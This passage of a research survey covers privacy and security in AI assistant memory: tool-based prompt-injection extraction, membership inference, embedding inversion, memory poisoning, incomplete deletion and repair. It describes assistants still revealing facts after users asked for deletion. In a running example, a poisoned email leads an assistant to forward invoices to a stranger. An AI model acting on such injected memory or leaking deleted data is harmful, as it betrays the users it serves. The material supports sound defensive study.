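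Users could notice the attack, because in the first scenario the agent answered only 61.5% of their requests properly, and they might well stop using a tool that failed so often. On the commercial agent platforms Dify and Coze, with Mem0 as the memory, SPORE extracted 29.5% to 67.5% of the test records, depending on the scenario. If the tool requires a login, its owner can also link the extracted records to a named user.

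RAG-Thief, an attack designed for document RAG, extracted 30.0% in the first scenario after the researchers adapted it to work through a tool. A memory system that summarises records and controls when to search gave some protection. SPORE extracted 55.0% from it, and the text obtained was less faithful to what users had said. These tests don't cover assistants that search memory only when they decide to.

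### Testing whether memory contains a fact

Membership inference began as a test of whether a model's training data included a particular text. Chen, Pang and Wang (2026), in *MRMMIA*, apply it to the memory of chat assistants. In their main definition, a statement $x$ is a member if some stored record $m_i$ is identical to it:

$$x=m_i\quad\text{for some } i$$

This definition gives a clear answer for every statement, but it fits memory awkwardly because the memory writer chooses the wording. Suppose an insurer wants to know whether a user is allergic to penicillin. If the record says "The user has a severe penicillin allergy", then "The user is severely allergic to penicillin" is not a member, although either statement would tell the insurer the same thing. The researchers also define a looser version that counts any record with the same meaning, but someone must then judge whether two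 statements mean the same thing.

Compression makes membership harder to test as well as to define. A record is often one short sentence, which affects the assistant's replies less than a long document would. The assistant may also infer a fact that isn't stored from other records, or guess it from general knowledge. In one example, memory included a record that a credit card app sends out promotions, but not that the user received them through the app. When asked directly whether the user did, the assistant seemed to confirm it. When also asked what in its memory supported the answer, it said only that the user "likely" received promotions that way.

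MRMMIA uses this difference. For each statement, a model writes five questions about separate details and adds a question about how the assistant knows. The attack then computes a score:

$$s=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\Big[M_r(x,q_i,r_i)+\log\bar P(r_i\mid q_i)+\max_{\ell}M_m(x,m_{i,\ell})\Big]$$

$M_r$ is a model's rating of how well the reply $r_i$ to question $q_i$ supports the statement. The second term measures the assistant's confidence in its wording, and the third measures the best match among the records it retrieved. An outsider who sees only the replies can use only the first term. Someone with access to token probabilities can add the second, and an insider with the system's logs can add the third.

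Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that their attack, MRMMIA, wrongly flagged 1% of statements that were not in memory. Across three datasets and two memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, an outsider detected 45% to 91% of the statements that were in memory, and an insider detected 86% to 99%. A method from document RAG that uses yes-or-no questions detected 0% to 50% from the outside. Without its questions about how the assistant knows, MRMMIA detected none at this threshold.

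A low false-positive rate can still produce many false alarms when few of the tested statements are in memory. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 statements about someone, ten of which are in memory. The attack detected 72% of stored statements on one dataset with Mem0, and at that rate it would flag about seven of the ten. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the other 990, it would add about ten false alarms, and more than half of the flagged statements would be wrong. The attack is therefore better for checking a specific suspicion than for testing many guesses.

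The tests used a small model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers put the records into memory directly, so the attacker started with the exact wording of each one. The attacker must also be able to question an assistant that uses the victim's memory. If each user has a separate memory store, the attacker would need access to the victim's account, or to an assistant that answers other people's messages using the victim's memory.

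### Recovering text from embeddings

Developers sometimes give a hosting company only the embeddings and keep the text themselves, assuming that nobody can read a list of numbers. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this is unsafe. Given an embedding $e$ from an embedding model $\phi$, their method, vec2text, looks for the text whose own embedding is closest to it:

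$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_{x}\cos(\phi(x),e)$$

Vec2text uses a trained model to make a first guess at the text behind an embedding. The attacker embeds the guess, and a second model uses the difference between that embedding and the original to correct it. After up to 50 rounds, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly with one embedding model. With an OpenAI model, it recovered 61% of passages of about that length but only 8% of passages averaging 81 tokens. On short extracts from clinical notes with invented names, it recovered 89% of full names. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) fairly closely reproduced the method's scores after one round of correction.

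Systems like Mem0 that store short facts are probably more exposed to embedding inversion than document collections, although none of the studies covered here inverted real memory records. An extracted fact such as "The user is severely allergic to penicillin" is well within the length range where vec2text works best, while the 100-word chunks that Lewis and colleagues indexed are long enough to be hard to recover exactly.

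In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested vec2text on newer commercial models with texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, vec2text recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts, 24.5% of general ones and 14.4% of Wikipedia passages, ignoring capitalization. The health prompts were not patient records, and stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to recover. But the researchers allowed only five rounds of correction and used a simpler search than Morris and colleagues' best setting, so a more persistent attacker might recover more.

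These attacks require the attacker to know the embedding model and be able to use it. Vec2text also needs separate training for each model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) introduced a method that works across embedding models without this training. The method recovered sensitive information from over 80% of a set of company emails.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can extract information from embeddings made by an unknown model. Different models arrange the same meanings in similar patterns, so the paper's method, vec2vec, can learn to translate the unknown model's embeddings into those of a known model without any examples of the same text embedded by both. The attacker then inverts the translated embeddings. For some pairs of models, this revealed information about as many as 80% of 50 emails,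 such as a name or the fact that an email concerned an expense report. The attack rarely recovered the original wording.

Vec2vec needs a large collection of embeddings from the unknown model to train on. In one test, it matched 92% of texts correctly after training on a million embeddings, 81% after 50,000 and 1% after 10,000. One person's memory would usually contain too few, but a stolen index of many users' records could contain enough.

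Removing the text and the users' names from a vector index doesn't anonymise it, because the embeddings may still encode both. *ALGEN* (2025) lists ways an attacker might get the embeddings, including a misconfigured database and a compromised connection between an agent and its store. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving embeddings access controls and retention rules suited to the text they came from.

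### Mitigations and their costs

| Mitigation | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent not to send private data | SPORE extracts 32.5% instead of 80.0% | Not reported |
| Have a model filter injections out of tool responses | SPORE extracts 54.0% instead of 80.0% | Not reported |
| Tell the assistant not to reveal or confirm memories | MRMMIA detects 68.9% instead of 72.1% | Not reported |
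| Add random noise to embeddings | Vec2text's reconstruction score falls to 13% of its original level | Search quality falls by about 2% |

The unreported loss of usefulness could be large. The instruction tested against MRMMIA told the assistant to use memories only for broad personalisation and not to confirm specific details. If the assistant obeyed fully, it couldn't answer when its own user asked "Where do I live?" In the test, the instruction provided almost no protection, though in principle it made the assistant less useful.

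Morris and colleagues tested noise only against an attacker who ignored it. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a network to remove the noise before inversion, which raised the reconstruction score on noisy embeddings to about two and a half times that of vec2text. Vec2text's score was low, so the gain doesn't mean full recovery, but noise alone is not a safe defence. The 2% loss in retrieval performance was also measured on document searches. It might be higher for one person's near-identical monthly invoices, where a small shift in the embeddings could change which record ranks first.

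Another proposal multiplies every embedding by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling each embedding to length 1, since the multiplication changes an embedding's length but not its direction.

Removing identifying details before storage would leave less to steal. The MEXTRA paper suggests this but doesn't test it, and warns that it could make records less useful as examples. In a personal assistant, those details are often the reason to keep the record.

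Gao and colleagues recommend that the platform classify records by sensitivity and limit which ones each tool can receive. A weather tool might receive the user's city but never an allergy or an invoice. Software would enforce the limit, so a tool couldn't bypass it by returning text that manipulates the model. They didn't test this either, and it depends on classifying each record correctly, including those that a memory writer has merged from several conversations.

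## Deleting a memory and repairing a poisoned one

Deleting a record would protect it better than any filter, provided that the deletion reached every copy. In a document collection, removing the file and rebuilding the index is usually enough. (A backup may still hold the file, and another document may quote it.) In conversational memory, a model keeps writing new records from old ones, and people use "deletion" for three different results:

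- Non-disclosure means that the assistant no longer reveals or confirms the fact.
- Record deletion means that the record is gone from the store.
- Complete deletion means that everything derived from the record is gone too, including summaries, embeddings and later records.

An assistant can stop mentioning a fact without deleting it. According to *Always-On Agents*, most research on forgetting uses decay, which lowers a record's ranking over time. This doesn't satisfy a deletion request, because the record stays in the store and the right query can still retrieve it.

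### Silence after a deletion request

*GateMem*, the benchmark for shared assistants, has 763 checkpoints that test forgetting. In these, someone states a sensitive detail, the assistant is later asked to delete it, and a subsequent question tests whether it can still be recovered. The table gives failure rates with GPT-5.4 for five of the seven methods tested.

| Method | Medical | Office | Education | Household |
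|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 2.3% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 11.4% |
| Plain RAG | 7.9% | 9.5% | 32.8% | 10.9% |
| RAG with policy | 4.0% | 6.3% | 16.1% | 14.1% |
| A-MEM | 6.8% | 11.7% | 37.2% | 10.9% |
| Mem0 | 5.6% | 14.4% | 15.0% | 9.2% |

Plain RAG failed on nearly a third of the education questions, but not all of these failures were leaks. A reply that reveals nothing can also count as a failure, for example if it refuses access instead of saying that the assistant has no such memory.

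Someone can ask for confirmation of a deleted detail instead of the detail itself. In one medical episode, a pharmacist asks whether a deleted instruction was to ask for a certain house manager after 6 PM. Answering "yes" would reveal the instruction, and truthfully answering "no" to each wrong guess would let someone find it by elimination. In the medical tests with GPT-4o-mini, yes/no questions easily caused failures, as did questions about deleted facts that had also been updated.

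*GateMem* tests behaviour and doesn't check whether data has been physically erased from databases, indexes or summaries. For example, the whole-history method has the lowest failure rate in three of the four settings, even though the deleted detail is still in the prompt. The prompt also contains the deletion request, which the model usually follows. Plain RAG may retrieve the detail without the request.

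### What users of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini can delete

Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, tried to delete facts from three commercial assistants.

| Assistant | What the user can delete | What happened in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Whole chats, and information in saved memories | The user asked it to forget a fact, which reappeared in the next exchange |
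| Copilot | Whole chats, and individual saved memories | The user removed a saved memory and asked Copilot to forget it, but Copilot later referred to it |
| Gemini | Whole chats, and individual prompts | The user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but other replies still gave the location away |

In ChatGPT and Copilot, saved memories and chats have separate controls, and deleting a saved memory leaves the chat it came from. According to Ohrimenko, OpenAI's documentation warns that removing information may require deleting the chat where the user mentioned it. The examples don't test whether deleting a chat also deletes the memories drawn from it, so deleting both is safer. Each example is a single demonstration and doesn't establish a failure rate, but the companies acknowledged Ohrimenko's reports.

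### Four records from one email

Suppose the invoice assistant keeps facts, summaries and linked notes. The stranger's email could then lead to four records:

| Record | Content | How it arose |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted fact | The user wants invoices forwarded to this address. | The memory writer stored the email's claim |
| Session summary | Handled Monday's email. Invoices now go to this address. | A model summarised the session |
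| Linked note | A genuine note on March's invoices, with the new address added to its description | A model linked the note to the fact and rewrote it |
| Later record | Sent April's invoices to this address. | The assistant acted on the fact, and the system stored that session |

If the user deletes only the extracted fact, the address remains in the other three records, and the assistant may forward May's invoices too. Yang and colleagues measured this propagation in MemoryDojo.

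A provenance graph, which links each record to what it came from, could extend the deletion to the other three, but it would have to hold more than a source label:

- For the summary, it needs a link to every message the model saw while writing, since the model may have used any of them.
- For the linked note, it needs the earlier version. The note is genuine, so the system should restore it, not delete it.
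- For the later record, it needs a link to the memories that the assistant retrieved before sending the invoices. A memory writer that receives only the transcript of April's session never sees the false fact, so a log of the writer's input would miss this link.

Ohrimenko's definition of deletion covers the later record because it treats the assistant's own messages as derived from whatever was in their context. Let $\mathrm{context}^{-1}(m)$ be the messages that the model generated with message $m$ in its context. The messages that depend on $m$ are then

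$$\mathrm{Dep}(m)=\{m\}\cup\bigcup_{m'\in \mathrm{context}^{-1}(m)}\mathrm{Dep}(m')$$

Deleting $m$ means removing all of $\mathrm{Dep}(m)$ and keeping everything else. $\mathrm{Dep}(m)$ is defined recursively because information can pass through several messages. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, the model receives only the last five messages. It still reveals the user's location after the message stating it has left that window, because an earlier reply that used the location is still in the window.

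This definition also requires removing messages that had $m$ in their context but don't mention it. If every prompt contains the whole history, deleting the user's first message means deleting every reply from the assistant. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, therefore includes only the most relevant past messages in each prompt.

### The cost of complete deletion

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) enforces this kind of deletion with encryption. Its system, LinEra, encrypts each record with a key computed partly from the keys of the records it came from. To forget a message, LinEra destroys its own ability to compute that message's key. Every record derived from the message then becomes unreadable, even in old backups, without the system having to find the copies.

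In one experiment, researchers planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a 7-billion-parameter model summarize the conversations and write down facts from them. They then deleted the messages that stated the secrets and gave a simulated attacker all the files and current keys.

| Method | Secrets recovered, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| A separate key for each record | 67 |
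| LinEra, linking each record to its three closest sources | 13 |
| LinEra, linking each record to everything the writer saw | 0 |

In the 13 cases, only the secret's topic remained. With separate keys, the attacker relied entirely on copies the model had made in other records.

Linking each record to everything the writer saw also destroys many harmless ones. If users delete a random share $p$ of messages, a record based on $f$ messages survives with a probability of about

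$$(1-p)^{f}$$

With 1% of messages deleted, a record based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on 100 messages has a 37% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of the derived records when the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, but 3.8% when it extracted facts from four messages at a time. Extracting facts this way also led to better answers before any deletion, with an F1 score of 31.8 against 27.8.

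The system can also rebuild what it lost by having the model summarise the affected sessions again without the deleted messages. For the whole-session design, deleting 1% of messages cut the F1 score to 13.8, and rebuilding restored it to 27.9. Rebuilding took one model call for each of 169 sessions.

Ameur and colleagues also tested Mem0's own delete function on a small store built from six messages. Afterwards no active memory mentioned the three secrets, but all three were still on disk, partly because Mem0 copies the text of deleted memories into a history database. Adding LinEra to Mem0 removed the secrets but left only one of 11 memories, because Mem0 includes the last ten messages in its memory writer's input each time.

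The encryption guarantee holds whichever model writes the records, but only if the links are complete. The main tests used conversations between two people, so they didn't include records like April's, which an assistant writes after acting on its own memory.

### Facts that other records imply

A provenance graph can't reach records that reveal a fact without being derived from it. In an example from *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. Other messages, some older than the user's statement, separately establish who was hired, who owns the firm, whom the owner married and that person's job. Anyone who combines them can work out the secret.

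Let $D$ be the messages that state the secret, and $\mathcal{S}$ the collection of smallest groups of other messages that imply it. A set of deletions $X$ is enough if

$$D\subseteq X\quad\text{and}\quad X\cap S\neq\emptyset\ \text{ for every } S\in\mathcal{S}$$

That is, it must remove every direct statement and at least one message from each group.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 456 invented secrets, five memory designs and four models. In the simplest design, deleting the direct statements cut correct answers from 91–95% to 57–60%. But given all the surviving evidence, the same models recovered 85% to 99% of the secrets across the five designs. The researchers then had a model choose ten more messages to delete, out of 20 that a search had found. This left 39% to 76% of the secrets recoverable, although five well-chosen deletions would have been enough to protect any one of them.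 The search was the main weakness, because it looked for messages resembling the deletion request and found only about half the evidence.

These figures describe a hard case. The researchers wrote roughly eight supporting messages for each secret, and real conversations may leave fewer clues. An ordinary questioner wouldn't receive all the relevant records at once. Still, an assistant may store all the information needed to answer a question even when it can no longer answer it.

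### Repairing a poisoned store

Repairing a poisoned memory means removing the false records and keeping the genuine ones. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, measured both with 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. After planting a malicious record, they gave the agent a general repair request that didn't identify it. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the record in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, kept all the required genuine memories in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. Deleting too much was therefore a more common failure than deleting too little.

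The table shows how often both parts of the repair succeeded. Each range covers three models.

| Memory system | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own files | 46–88% | 37–51% |
| Mem0 | 35–86% | 32–62% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 39–87% | 32–55% |
| A-MEM | 88–93% | 21–49% |

A-MEM gave the best results with OpenClaw and some of the worst with HERMES, so the memory system alone doesn't determine whether a repair will work. Late repairs are probably harder than the test suggests, because each one in the test started before the agent had acted on the planted record and saved a record like "Sent April's invoices to this address."

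An operator can instead repair the store with a program. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, tested seven procedures on a store with 30 planted records, scoring each one by

$$\text{score}=\frac{2EU}{E+U}\times R$$

$E$ measures how much of the poison the procedure removed, $U$ how much useful memory it kept, and $R$ how well the store resisted the poison's return. Doing nothing and wiping the whole store both score zero. Removing every record from an untrusted source scored highest, at 0.64, while a set of detectors that search the text for injection patterns and leaked secrets scored 0.036. Removal by source requires source labels, which memory writers often lose.

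Wiping the store was the only automatic procedure that removed harmful instructions embedded in genuine records from trusted sources. The rewritten note on March's invoices poses a similar problem. Munirathinam's recovery tool sets such records aside for a person to review.

The repair would be easier if the system had kept an earlier version of the note. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a memory system that never overwrites a revision. A movable tag marks the current revision, and normal searches skip outdated ones. An operator could move the tag back to the version from before the email. Restoring the entire store to its state before the email would remove all four records without needing a provenance graph, but it would also remove everything genuine the assistant had learned since.

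Ameur and colleagues mention two further approaches. One replays the agent's work without the unwanted input, which they consider resource-intensive. The other, MemoRepair, withdraws the memories derived from a deleted source, but someone who later steals the storage may still be able to read them.

### Keeping the history or erasing it

After the invoice fraud, the later record is evidence of which invoices the assistant sent and where. Complete deletion would remove that evidence along with the false fact. But a user who regrets mentioning a diagnosis wants no copy left. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay".

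Kumiho keeps the full history so that it can be audited, while LinEra protects privacy by making even the backups unreadable. Memorywire, Munirathinam's proposed common format for memory systems, supports both approaches. By default, deletion hides a record but preserves the audit trail, and a separate option erases it for privacy requests. This is sensible as long as users can see which kind of deletion was performed. Mem0 shows what can go wrong otherwise. Its history database would help an investigator, but it also kept the secrets that Mem0 was instructed to delete during the test.

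After LinEra erases the text of records, the links between them, their sizes and their dates stay readable. An investigator could see that one email led to several records but could not read the address in them, and so could not trace the invoices. For someone hiding a diagnosis, even the dates and links might reveal too much. Ameur and colleagues leave concealing them to future work.

In the invoice case, the user could save a copy of the four records outside the assistant, for the bank or the police, before erasing them from memory. This would preserve the evidence in a place the assistant can't search.
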